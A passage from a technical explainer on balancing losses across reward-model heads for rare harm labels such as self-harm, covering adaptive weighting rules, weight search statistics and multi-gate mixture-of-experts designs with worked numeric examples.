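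The same developers had better results from leaving out hard pairs. When they added all the safety pairs built on prompts designed to trick an assistant, general preference accuracy fell by more than safety improved on their internal test set. When they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, safety scores improved and general accuracy hardly changed. This approach is close to the opposite of focal loss, and its results suggest that some of the hardest pairs had wrong labels or conflicted with the main objective.

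## Balancing the losses of different heads

The head weight $\lambda_k$ multiplies the whole loss of head $k$, whereas a positive weight rescales only the positive examples within one label. If training updates the shared backbone, the head weights affect how much each head influences it, in addition to any weighting implicit in the averaging rule. The examples below count every label equally.

### What determines a head's pull

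For a linear head, the gradient that reaches the backbone is

$$\lambda_k\, c_k\;\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,m_{ik}=1}\frac{\partial \ell_{ik}}{\partial r_k}\; w_k^\top\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i,y_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

where $c_k$ is the head's coverage and $n_k$ its number of labels. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is $2(r_k-s_k)$ for squared error and $p_k-t_k$ for binary cross-entropy.

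Suppose the helpfulness head in the invented data set predicts ratings on a 0-to-4 scale with an average error of 0.8 points. The derivative of its loss has an average size of 1.6. For a self-harm head that gives every response a 1% risk, the derivative is 0.01 on the 4,950 harmless responses and −0.99 on the fifty harmful ones, an average size of 0.02. Other things being equal, each helpfulness label contributes about 80 times as much to the gradient as a self-harm label. There are also 20 times as many helpfulness labels, so the ratio of their total contributions is about 1,600 to 1. Converting the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale would divide the helpfulness loss by 16 and reduce the ratio to about 100 to 1.

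The gradient that reaches the backbone through a head also depends on the head's weights $w_k$. A head that gives every response the same score has weights near zero, so it passes almost no gradient to the backbone, however large $\lambda_k$ is. The head must first learn to use features that the backbone already has. With the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, a larger $\lambda_k$ barely speeds this up, because the factor cancels in the head's updates.

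Large head weights amplify label errors too. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) considers two tasks that have the same underlying relationship but differ in label noise. Putting more weight on the clean task reduces the noise that the other task adds to the shared model. By that reasoning, a head's weight should depend on the quality of its labels as well as their number.

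### Low losses without detection

Adaptive rules set the head weights during training, using each head's loss or gradient. Rare harms are a problem for these rules because a head's loss can fall a long way before the head detects anything. If 1% of responses involve self-harm, a self-harm head that starts by predicting 50% for every response has a loss of 0.693. When it predicts 1% for every response, its loss is 0.056, which is 92% lower, but it still doesn't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones.

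The table compares this head with the helpfulness head and with a noisy version of the self-harm head, in which a random 5% of responses have the wrong label. In the noisy version, about 295 responses would be labeled harmful, but fewer than 50 of them would actually be harmful. Each self-harm head predicts its own positive rate for every response. The helpfulness figures are invented.

| Head | Loss at the start | Loss now | Lowest possible loss |
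|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Self-harm, correct labels | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Self-harm, noisy labels | 0.693 | 0.224 | 0.199 |

### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, learn the weights along with the rest of the network. They assume that each task's labels contain noise of a fixed size $\sigma_k$. For a regression head (1) and a classification head (2), this leads approximately to the total

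$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2}L_1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}L_2 + \log\sigma_1 + \log\sigma_2$$

A larger $\sigma_k$ lowers the head's weight, and the logarithm keeps $\sigma_k$ from growing without limit. On two pairs of vision tasks, the learned weights gave a lower depth error than any fixed weights that Kendall and colleagues tried.

For fixed losses, the total is lowest when $\sigma_1^2 = L_1$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 2L_2$, so each head gets a weight of $1/(2L_k)$. With correct labels, the self-harm head gets a weight of 8.9 and the helpfulness head 0.78. The rule therefore gives more weight to the self-harm head, which always predicts "safe", and this offsets part of its disadvantage. But it does so because the harm is rare, not because the labels are reliable. With noisy labels, the self-harm head's weight falls to 2.2, about a quarter as much but still almost three times the helpfulness head's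 weight.

Uncertainty weighting can undo other corrections. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that at the best $\sigma_k$, any fixed factor on a task's loss cancels out, so multiplying the self-harm loss by 20 would change nothing. A positive weight of 99 would only partly cancel. It raises the loss of the best constant prediction to 1.37, which lowers the head weight to 0.36. Each positive example then has a total weight of 36, four times its weight without the positive weight.

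If the program masks the loss where labels are missing but still adds $\log\sigma_k$ for every response, the best weight becomes $1/(2c_kL_k)$, with $L_k$ averaged over the labelled responses. This weight also cancels the effect of coverage, $c_k$, and the self-harm head's weight rises from 8.9 to 179.

The learned weights also take time to adjust. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, tried two different starting values for the weights on a collection of indoor images. The two sets took about 100 passes through the data to converge, a quarter of the training. A reward model that trains for only one or two passes may therefore end with weights close to their starting values.

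Kirchdorfer and colleagues avoid the delay by calculating the inverse of each loss in every batch and applying a softmax, so that the weights add up to 1. This could work badly for a rare label. For example, a batch might contain five responses labeled for self-harm, all scored at 1% risk. If all five labels are negative, the average loss is 0.01, and at a softmax temperature of 20 the self-harm head gets 99% of the weight. If one is positive, the loss is 0.93 and the head gets 49%. The head therefore gets the least weight in the batches that contain a harmful response. A running average of the loss would reduce this effect.

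If the backbone memorises the fifty positives, the head's weight can become very large, reaching 500 at a loss of 0.001. In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) observed that uncertainty weights grew too large as the losses dropped, and that training soon deteriorated because nothing limited the sum of the weights. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also found uncertainty weighting prone to overfitting. The total loss can become negative, as *Dynamic Restrained Uncertainty Weighting Loss for Multitask Learning of Vocal Expression* (2022) notes, but a revised logarithmic term prevents this.

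### Learned weights for human ratings

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) applies uncertainty weighting to a reward model that scores the movements of simulated robots rather than text. The model has one score and two losses. A classification loss trains it to predict which rating class a short stretch of behaviour belongs to, and a squared error compares the score with a number derived from the same rating. Each loss $L_k$ becomes $L_k/(2\sigma_k^2) + \log\sigma_k$, with its own learned $\sigma_k$.

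The tests covered six control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs, with two to six rating classes. Each setting used 2,000 synthetic ratings, 4 million training steps and ten runs. The learned weights consistently did better than an earlier method that used only classification, and in most settings they did better than fixed, equal weights of 0.5. On the pole and on a two-legged walker, equal weights or the squared error alone did slightly better in some cases.

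This supports learning the balance between two losses that measure the same thing on different scales. It provides little evidence about sparse labels, because every rated example contributes to both losses. The ratings were imbalanced because early behaviour came from a random policy and mostly received low ratings. But the study measures the average reward the robots earned, not how well the model recognised the less common ratings.

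### GradNorm

Chen and colleagues balance gradients instead of losses. Let $G_k$ be the length of the gradient of $\lambda_k L_k$ on the last shared layer, $\bar G$ the average over heads, and $\rho_k$ a measure of how slowly head $k$ has learned:

$$\rho_k = \frac{L_k(t)/L_k(0)}{\text{average of } L_j(t)/L_j(0) \text{ over heads}}, \qquad G_k \;\to\; \bar G\,\rho_k^{\,a}$$

At each step, the program adjusts the head weights to bring every $G_k$ closer to its target, then rescales the weights to sum to the number of heads. With $a=0$, all heads get gradients of equal length. A larger $a$ gives longer gradients to the heads whose loss has fallen least.

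In a test with two tasks whose outputs differed in scale by a factor of 100, equal weights kept the model from learning the task with smaller outputs, and GradNorm corrected this. On indoor images with three kinds of label, GradNorm lowered the error in identifying surfaces and objects from 70.1% with equal weights to 67.8%, and it improved the other two tasks. It computed each task's gradient on only the last shared layer, which kept the extra training time to about 5%. By contrast, *MultiBalance* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods which compute these gradients on all shared parameters slowed training of Meta's recommendation models by 70% to 80%.

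For a rare harm, GradNorm does roughly the reverse of uncertainty weighting. The loss of the self-harm head with correct labels has fallen to 8% of its starting value, while the helpfulness loss has fallen only to 40%. With $a = 1.5$, the value Chen and colleagues used on the indoor images, the target gradient for helpfulness is eleven times as long as the one for self-harm. The self-harm loss fell because the head came to predict "always safe", but GradNorm treats the drop as fast learning and gives the head less weight.

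The result also depends on how the head is initialised. If the developer sets the initial bias so that the head predicts the 1% positive rate, the loss starts at 0.056 and has not fallen. The target gradient for self-harm is then about four times as large as for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues suggest using a theoretical starting loss when the measured one depends on initialisation. That loss is 0.693 for a yes-or-no label, which brings back the original problem. The entropy of the positive rate, 0.056 here, would be a better reference for a rare label.

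Noisy labels increase the self-harm head's share of the gradient. With noisy labels, the self-harm loss has fallen only to 32% of its starting value, so the head's target gradient norm, relative to the helpfulness head's, is eight times as large as it is with correct labels.

### Weighting by the rate of loss decrease

A simpler rule needs only the recent losses. *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (2018) calls it Dynamic Weight Average:

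$$\lambda_k(t) = \frac{K\exp\big(v_k(t-1)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(v_j(t-1)/T\big)}, \qquad v_k(t-1) = \frac{L_k(t-1)}{L_k(t-2)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of heads and $T$ is a temperature, usually 2. The value of $v_k$ is 1 for a head whose loss has stopped falling and 0.5 for one whose loss has halved. If the self-harm head is stuck predicting "safe" while the helpfulness loss falls by 10%, their weights are 1.03 and 0.97, respectively. As long as no loss rises, no head can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another, which is far too little to offset the differences in scale and coverage. A noisy head whose loss has levelled off gets the same weight as a clean head stuck predicting "safe".

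The original version averages each loss over a whole pass through the data, so training that lasts one or two passes would end before the rule had two earlier losses to compare. With shorter windows, the average depends heavily on how many positives fall in each window. A window of twenty batches contains about 100 self-harm labels, of which one is positive on average. If one window has no positives and the next has two, the average loss rises tenfold although the head hasn't changed, and the rule then gives that head nearly all the weight.

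Some rules instead lower a task's weight when its loss rises. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one that gives a task zero weight if its loss rose on the previous step. Under this rule, a positive example in one batch could raise the self-harm head's loss and so give that head zero weight in the next batch.

### Excess risk and noisy labels

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, tested the effect of many wrong labels in one task. On images that each contain two handwritten digits, they replaced labels for one digit at random. GradNorm quickly moved much of the weight to the noisy task, and accuracy on the clean one fell. When the labels of one task in a four-task image collection were entirely random, every adaptive method they compared except their own failed. Their comparison did not include uncertainty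 weighting, which lowers the weight of a noisy task.

He, Zhou and colleagues tested a method that chooses the weights using a clean validation set, which was 20% of the image collection with correct labels. Performance still fell sharply at high noise levels. When the noisy task does poorly on the clean data, the method can raise its weight, but the training labels for that task are still wrong.

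Their own rule uses excess risk, the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. Each head's weight grows in proportion to $\exp(\eta E_k)$, where $E_k$ is the estimated gap and $\eta$ is a step size. They divide each gap by its starting value so that heads with different losses are comparable. In the table above, the remaining gaps are 13% for helpfulness, 8% for self-harm with correct labels and 5% for self-harm with noisy labels, so the noisy head gets the least weight.

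In practice nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so He, Zhou and colleagues estimate the gap to it from the gradients on the backbone. This works less well for a head that always predicts "safe". Its weights $w_k$ are near zero, so the gradients are tiny and the estimated gap can be close to zero, even though the head hasn't learned to tell safe from unsafe.

### Large gradients without large gains

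In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large gradient means that a task has much to gain. They studied policy training, the stage at which reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself. They trained three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks, with rule-based rewards for correct answers. One mixture combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, and another combined three mathematics data sets of different difficulty. Each training example was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture.

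In the mathematics mixture, squared gradients for basic arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for the other tasks, but the reward for arithmetic improved the least in the second half of training. In the broader mixture, squared gradients for programming were up to 15 times as large as those for mathematics, and programming was also among the tasks that gained least.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues then sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the broader mixture and from 69.7% to 66.0% on mathematics. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose slightly on mathematics, from 63.3% to 64.2%, but fell on the broader mixture.

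They also offer a theoretical reason. Under standard assumptions about a loss $L_k$ with minimum $L_k^*$,

$$2\mu_k \;\leq\; \frac{\|\nabla L_k\|^2}{L_k - L_k^*} \;\leq\; 2\beta_k$$

The constants $\mu_k$ and $\beta_k$ describe how curved each task's loss is. A shrinking gradient can show that one head is approaching its minimum, but because these constants differ between tasks, comparing the gradients of two heads doesn't show which is further from its minimum.

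A rule that gives more weight to heads with large gradients is therefore hard to justify. GradNorm instead evens gradients out, but the study does not test any method that does this. The study also leaves open whether the imbalance occurs in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how a reward model trains.

Their method of measuring gradients bears more directly on sparse labels. If $\hat g$ is the average gradient of $B$ random examples and $\Sigma$ the covariance of single-example gradients, then

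$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{B}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

The second term is noise, and it is larger for a head with fewer labels in the batch. Suppose two heads both have a true squared gradient of 1 and a $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ of 100. With 100 helpfulness labels the expected measurement is 2, and with five self-harm labels it is 21. GradNorm with $a=0$ would then cut the self-harm weight to about a third of the helpfulness weight, although the true gradients are equal. Wu, Samanta and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the batch into halves and taking the inner product of the two average gradients. With five labels this estimate is still very noisy, so it has to be averaged over many steps.

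### Reweighting criteria during policy training

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts weights automatically, but it does so while the assistant trains and leaves the model that scores the assistant's responses unchanged. This judge model scores each response from 0 to 10 on every criterion in a rubric, such as clarity or following a particular instruction. The weights are combination weights rather than head weights, because they determine how these scores combine into one reward and don't affect what the judge can detect.

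For each prompt, the assistant writes eight responses. The method computes $P_k$, the average score on criterion $k$ divided by 10, with more weight on the responses that earned a higher overall reward. The new weight is

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; (1-P_k+\epsilon)^{\gamma}\, w_k, \qquad \gamma = 2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $w_k$ the original weight. The program then rescales the new weights to keep their sum unchanged. If two criteria start with equal weights, one with $P_k = 0.4$ gets about 144 times the weight of one with $P_k = 0.95$.

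Across three Qwen models and six benchmarks, the better version of Focal Reward raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. On criteria that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had scored below 5, the share of responses that passed on general prompts rose from 39.2% with fixed weights to 47.4% with Focal Reward. On easy criteria, it went from 88.6% to 88.2%. Updating the weights seems to matter, since the average on general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the level of equal weights, when Huang and colleagues froze the new weights at their first values.

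The method suits criteria that are hard to satisfy, but criteria that penalize rare harms are usually easy to satisfy. If seven of eight responses score 10 out of 10 for not encouraging self-harm and one scores 0, $P_k$ is roughly 0.88. The criterion then gets about a sixteenth of the weight of one on which the responses average 5. If all eight are safe, the weight is close to zero, which does no damage on that prompt because the criterion doesn't distinguish the responses. A developer using this method with safety criteria could set a minimum weight for them.

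### Searching for weights

A simple alternative to adaptive rules is to train with several sets of fixed weights and keep the best. Kirchdorfer and colleagues count 36 combinations of weights for three tasks in steps of 0.1. They tried each combination with three learning rates, and only three of the 108 training runs beat separately trained models. He, Chen and colleagues add that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and that adding or removing a task can make the old weights harmful.

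The step size used to search for weights also matters. On street scenes with two tasks, the best weights that Kirchdorfer and colleagues found were 0.02 and 0.98, which steps of 0.1 would have missed. With a small network, the model was on average 1.9% worse than separate models when it used these weights, compared with 9.0% for uncertainty weighting and 59.9% for equal weights. With a larger, pretrained network, the figures were 2.1%, 0.5% and 5.3% respectively. The choice of weights may therefore matter less for a large network, although all their tests used images with complete labels.

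For the invented data set, a developer could keep the helpfulness weight at 1 and try self-harm weights of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The developer has to measure both heads, because choosing by total loss would favour whichever head has the larger loss, and choosing by helpfulness alone would usually favour a low self-harm weight. One workable rule is to discard every setting that lowers helpfulness accuracy by more than half a point, then pick the remaining setting with the highest self-harm AUPRC.

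Averaging the two results into one number is riskier. Kirchdorfer and colleagues rank settings by the average relative change across tasks. If the validation set has ten positives, catching nine instead of eight raises recall from 80% to 90%, a relative gain of 12.5%. In the average, that gain would cancel out a fall in helpfulness accuracy from 72% to 63%.

The small number of positives also makes comparisons between settings unreliable. The standard error of helpfulness accuracy is about half a point on 10,000 validation pairs, while the standard error of self-harm recall is about 13 points on ten positives. The search therefore gives a precise estimate of how much a higher self-harm weight reduces helpfulness accuracy, but a very poor estimate of how much it improves self-harm recall.

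Comparing settings on the same ten positives removes some of the noise, but not enough. Only the positives on which two settings disagree count in the comparison. By a standard sign test, one setting must catch at least six positives that the other misses, even if it misses none that the other catches, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the original setting already catches eight of the ten, no new setting can show a significant improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in recall from 80% to 90%, a developer would need roughly 150 positives if 15% of them are caught only by the new setting and 5% only by the old one. At a positive rate of 1%, finding that many would take about 15,000 random checks.

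Trying more settings also inflates the measured recall of the best one. If the models trained with all five weights have a true recall of 80% and their errors are independent, the best of the five will show an average recall of 93% on ten positives. Real runs tend to miss the same responses, so the inflation is probably smaller, but the developer still needs fresh positives to measure the chosen model. Cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest five times over, uses all fifty positives in the comparison but requires 25 training runs instead of five.

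## Multi-gate mixture-of-experts models

A head weight scales one label's loss, but all the losses still update the same shared parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of the network into parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a gate sets how much each expert contributes. If every label has its own gate, the self-harm head can rely on one expert and the helpfulness head on others. This separation is not guaranteed, and a head with far more labels can still shape every expert.

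### Five ways to share a network

The table lists five designs for the layers between the backbone and the scores.

| Design | Layers above the backbone | Layers that a helpfulness rating updates |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | One hidden layer with an output for every label | The whole hidden layer |
| Separate heads | A small network for each label | The helpfulness network |
| One gate | Several experts, mixed in the same proportions for every label | All experts and the gate |
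| One gate per label (MMoE) | Several experts, mixed in different proportions for each label | All experts, in proportion to the helpfulness gate, and that gate |
| Shared and specific experts (CGC, PLE) | Some experts open to every label, others reserved for one | The shared experts, the helpfulness experts and the helpfulness gate |

OpenAI's moderation classifier has a separate head for each of its eight harm categories, a small network with 256 hidden units. Markov and colleagues found that this design needed fewer parameters and avoided interference between categories better than a single deep network with eight outputs. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A likely reason is that common categories determine what most units in a shared hidden layer respond to, whereas a rare category's own hidden layer receives gradients only from its own label.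 All eight heads still use the same backbone features.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced the design with one gate per label, usually abbreviated to MMoE, in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts*. They developed it for recommender systems, where one model may have to predict both whether a user will watch a film and whether the user will like it. In *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2020) added experts that each serve only one task. A single level of their design is called customized gate control (CGC), and PLE stacks several levels. According to Datawhale's *PLE Tutorial*, PLE is meant to prevent the seesaw phenomenon, in which improving one task makes another worse.

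### One response through two gates

Let $f$ be the backbone's features for a response and $E_1, \dots, E_m$ the experts. In MMoE, head $k$ computes its score in three steps:

$$g_k = \text{softmax}(V_k f), \qquad h_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_{kj}\,E_j(f), \qquad r_k = w_k^\top h_k + b_k$$

The gate turns the features into one weight per expert, with the weights summing to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the experts' outputs and computes its score from that average. Only the matrix $V_k$, the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ are specific to head $k$.

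Suppose a response advises a user on hiding cuts from their family, and three experts turn its features into the pairs of numbers (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, −1). The helpfulness gate gives the experts weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so the helpfulness head receives the mixture (1.5, 0). With weights of (2, 0), the head predicts a rating of 3 out of 4. The self-harm gate gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the self-harm head receives the mixture (0.3, 2.3). With weights of (−0.5, 1) and a constant of −3, this head produces a logit of −0.85, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 30%.

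With a single gate halfway between these two, both heads would receive the mixture (0.9, 1.15). The same heads would then predict a rating of 1.8 and a risk of 9%. Training could adjust the heads to compensate, but both would still receive the same two numbers.

CGC uses the same equations with some gate weights fixed at zero, so the helpfulness and self-harm heads cannot use each other's experts.

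Ma and colleagues observed that the accuracy of ordinary multi-task models depends heavily on how the tasks are related. They tested MMoE on synthetic data in which they could control this relationship, and it did better than the baseline models when the tasks were less related. It was also easier to train, though how much easier depended on the randomness in the data and in the initial weights. MMoE also improved results on a public classification benchmark and in a large content recommendation system at Google.

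This result is encouraging for helpfulness and self-harm, which are only loosely related. But the synthetic experiments varied the similarity between tasks, not the number of labels per task, so they don't show whether a gate protects a label with fifty positive examples.

### How much each head shapes an expert

The gate also determines how much a head's loss changes an expert. Let $\phi_j$ be the parameters of expert $j$. For one response, the chain rule gives

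$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_j} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, g_{kj}\left(\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial h_k}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial E_j}{\partial \phi_j}$$

Each head's influence on an expert is therefore its gradient multiplied by its gate weight for that expert. In the invented data set, with ratings on a 0-to-1 scale, the helpfulness gradient is about 100 times the self-harm gradient. Suppose the self-harm gate gives one expert a weight of 0.9 and the helpfulness gate gives it 0.5. Helpfulness then contributes $100 \times 0.5 = 50$ and self-harm contributes $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$, so helpfulness still accounts for 98% of the total.

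If the helpfulness gate falls to 0.1, the helpfulness head still contributes eleven times as much gradient as the self-harm head. The two contributions are equal only when the gate falls to 0.009, and the self-harm head supplies 90% of the gradient only when it falls to 0.001. Giving the self-harm head a weight of 10 would make the contributions equal at 0.09, so head weights and gates can be used together.

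The self-harm labels also have no direct way to lower the helpfulness gate. If $a_{kj}$ is the number that gate $k$ computes for expert $j$ before the softmax, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_{kj}} = g_{kj}\left(\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial h_k}\right)^{\!\top}\big(E_j - h_k\big)$$

This formula for the helpfulness gate contains only the helpfulness loss, so training lowers the gate's weight on an expert when that expert makes the helpfulness score worse than the current mixture does. But early in training the helpfulness gradient dominates every expert, so each one is likely to become useful for helpfulness, which leaves little pressure to lower its weight. The self-harm gate, by contrast, has 16,384 weights (4,096 features × four experts) but only fifty positives from which to learn which expert to use.

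Because the gates take the response as input, an expert can also specialise by topic. If the helpfulness gate gives an expert a weight of 0.5 on 1% of responses and zero on the rest, the average weight is 0.005, which is below the break-even point if helpfulness gradients are about equally large on all responses. The self-harm labels can then contribute more of that expert's gradient than the helpfulness ratings do. However, the helpfulness ratings that train the expert would be those for conversations about self-harm, where the two labels are most likely to conflict.

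The gates do not protect the backbone. Each gate's weights add up to 1, so the gradient from a helpfulness loss is not systematically weaker when it reaches the backbone through four experts instead of a single network. Four experts that each reduce 4,096 features to 256 have about 4.2 million weights in total, or 0.05% of an 8-billion-parameter backbone. They therefore add negligible computation, but nearly all the shared parameters are in the backbone, below the gates.

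CGC stops tasks from influencing each other's experts, so no helpfulness label can change the self-harm expert. But that expert has about a million weights and only fifty positive examples, so it may do worse than a simple linear head, as the small neural network did on Foo and Khoo's self-harm texts.

### Three failures at Kuaishou

The most detailed account of these designs in practice is *HoME* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service with 400 million daily users. Kuaishou's model predicts more than 20 things a user might do with a video, such as clicking on it, commenting or adding it to a collection. The most common actions can have 100 times as many positive labels as the rarest. Kuaishou had benefited from switching to MMoE, but for several years every attempt to extend it failed, including adding more experts, more layers and task-specific experts.

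The first fault was expert collapse. The MMoE model had six experts, and the gates of all the main tasks gave the sixth a weight of over 0.98 in most cases. Its average output was about 100 times smaller than that of the others, and Wang, Cao and colleagues think that these differences in scale prevented the gates from weighing the experts fairly. The other five experts then shared less than 2% of the gate weight, and because each expert's gradient is multiplied by its gate weight, they could learn very little. More than 90% of the experts' outputs were also zero, because their activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and passes no gradient back through them.

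After fixing the collapse, the developers moved to CGC and found what they call expert degradation. The model had two experts that all tasks could use, but the first served almost only one task and the second almost only another. The gradient formula predicts this when one task's gradient is much larger than the rest, but the paper reports gate weights and does not measure gradients.

The third fault, expert underfitting, most directly concerns rare labels. Some sparse tasks had a private expert, but their gates gave it little weight and put most of the weight on the shared experts. The proposed explanation is that the shared experts learned from many frequent tasks, while the private experts had too few positives to become useful. A private self-harm expert could fail in the same way. Helpfulness gradients wouldn't update it, but the self-harm score would still come mostly from shared experts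 that those gradients had updated.

### What each remedy added

To prevent collapse, the developers normalised each expert's outputs across the batch to a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. ReLU would then have set half of the outputs to zero, so they replaced it with Swish, a smooth function that lets small negative values through.

To prevent degradation, the model divides its tasks into two groups, one for watching time and one for interactions such as likes and comments. Each task can use experts shared by all tasks, experts shared only within its group, and its own experts. A first layer of experts, divided in the same way, prepares their inputs.

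Two further gates are meant to help the experts of sparse tasks. A feature gate multiplies each input feature by a learned factor between 0 and 2, separately for each expert, so that experts do not have to compete over identical inputs. A self-gate adds an expert's output directly to the next layer's input, which shortens the path gradients take back to that expert.

The next table shows results for clicks, a frequent behaviour, and for adding a video to a collection, a sparse one. The measure, GAUC, is the chance that the model ranks a positive above a negative for the same user, averaged over users and weighted by their activity. All models except the first use the normalised experts.

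| Model | Parameters (millions) | Click | Collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMoE | 225 | 69.38 | 80.12 |
| MMoE with normalised experts | 225 | 69.62 | 80.27 |
| One expert per task, no gates | 279 | 69.85 | 80.51 |
| CGC | 326 | 69.89 | 80.53 |
| PLE | 351 | 69.92 | 80.57 |
| HoME's layers, with all experts shared | 203 | 69.65 | 80.35 |
| With task groups | 202 | 69.83 | 80.60 |
| With self-gates too | 205 | 69.89 | 80.62 |
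| With first-layer feature gates too | 268 | 69.95 | 80.71 |
| Full HoME | 292 | 69.98 | 80.77 |

Grouping the tasks gave the largest gain in the lower half of the table, 0.25 points on the sparse behaviour, and added no parameters. The feature gates added 0.15 points but needed 88 million more parameters. Some of that gain may come from the larger size, because the version without feature gates also reached 80.77 with four experts in place of each one and 321 million parameters. The self-gates added 0.02 points on the sparse behaviour and 0.06 on clicks, so these results do not show that self-gates particularly help sparse tasks.

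A model with one expert per task and no gates did better than MMoE on both behaviours, though it had 24% more parameters. Adding shared experts and gates, which turns that model into CGC, added another 46 million parameters and raised the result on the sparse behaviour by only 0.02 points. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's preference for separate heads and suggest trying separate heads before building gates.

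The full model improved on the original MMoE by 0.38 to 0.67 GAUC points in all eight reported behaviours, so the sparse tasks did not gain at the expense of the frequent ones. The differences are small, but the developers consider even 0.03 to 0.05 points enough to affect revenue. GAUC does not fall as positives become rarer, so a model can score well on it and still have a high rate of false alarms, which AUPRC would reveal.

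### The online results

The paper's abstract reports a 0.954% gain in play time per user among live users, while its introduction reports gains of 0.636% and 0.735%. In the detailed results, average play time rose by 0.311% in the main app's single-video view, 0.474% in a lighter version of the app and 0.169% in the main app's two-column view. The abstract's figure equals the sum of these three gains, although no group of users experienced that total. The introduction's figures come from a separate column for play time in the first two settings. The three separate gains are the relevant figures because the developers name average play time as their main measure.

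Wang, Cao and colleagues say that rarer behaviours gained more. Their results support this in the two single-video settings, where comments, shares and follows rose by 1.4% to 2.2% and likes by 0.2% to 0.6%. In the two-column view, comments rose by 0.5%, less than the 0.9% rise in clicks. In the lighter app, play time rose but the number of videos watched fell by 0.17%.

These results show that a multi-gate model can improve many tasks at once without reducing performance on the main objective, but they don't cover the kind of scarcity that a harm label has. Kuaishou's service records 50 billion interactions a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 records would still supply five million positives daily. The fifty positives in the invented data set are few in absolute terms as well as relative to helpfulness.

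Grouping is the easiest remedy to transfer to reward models. A developer could give all harm labels a common group of experts and exclude the helpfulness and correctness ratings from it. The self-harm head could then learn from positive examples of violence and harassment without competing with helpfulness inside those experts. The harm labels would still compete with each other, and a common one such as toxicity might dominate a shared harm expert, as single tasks did with shared experts at Kuaishou.

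### MMoE with missing labels

*Beyond a Single Story* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies MMoE to hotel and product reviews, where most attribute labels are missing because reviewers mention only some of what they care about. In its hotel sample, fewer than half of the reviews mentioned three of the six attributes, which range from cleanliness to price. The model predicts the user's overall rating and their opinion on each attribute. It fills in missing labels by majority vote among up to 15 other reviewers of the same item. Combining as few as ten reviewers raised attribute coverage to over 80%.

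The model did better than earlier recommenders on four data sets, but it has only two gates, one for the rating and one shared by all the attributes, so a rarely mentioned attribute has no gate of its own. The model can borrow labels because several guests can judge the same hotel room. A developer can't do the same for self-harm, because an unchecked response has no labels from other annotators to borrow.

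### Mixture-of-experts reward models

Several reward models also use experts and gates, but each of their gates serves a single overall score.

| Model | What the gate reads | What the gate decides |
|---|---|---|
| MMoE, for comparison | Features of the example, once per label | How each label mixes the experts |
| DMoERM | Task category of the input | Which complete reward model scores it |
| UMM-RM | Each token, inside the backbone | Which subnetworks process that token |
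| PrefMoE | A robot's recorded movements | How to mix several reward scores |
| Sparse reward experts | The prompt | How to mix several reward scores |

ArmoRM also has a gate, but it weighs 19 finished scores and does not mix experts.

In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) first measured interference between kinds of prompt. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on role-play comparisons ranked 56.7% of role-play pairs correctly, and adding comparisons for casual chat and creative writing lowered this to 52.0%. Accuracy on the other two kinds also fell by about 3 points each. These accuracies are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Zhang and colleagues found that joint training helped with larger models, so the interference may not occur in every reward model.

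DMoERM has two layers. A small frozen network sorts each input into one of five categories, such as role-play or factual questions, and sends it to the reward model for that category. Within that reward model, each quality, such as empathy in role-play, has its own expert, which is a small set of weights (a LoRA adapter) added to the category's model. Training on one quality does not change the other experts. A small network combines all the experts' outputs into one reward.

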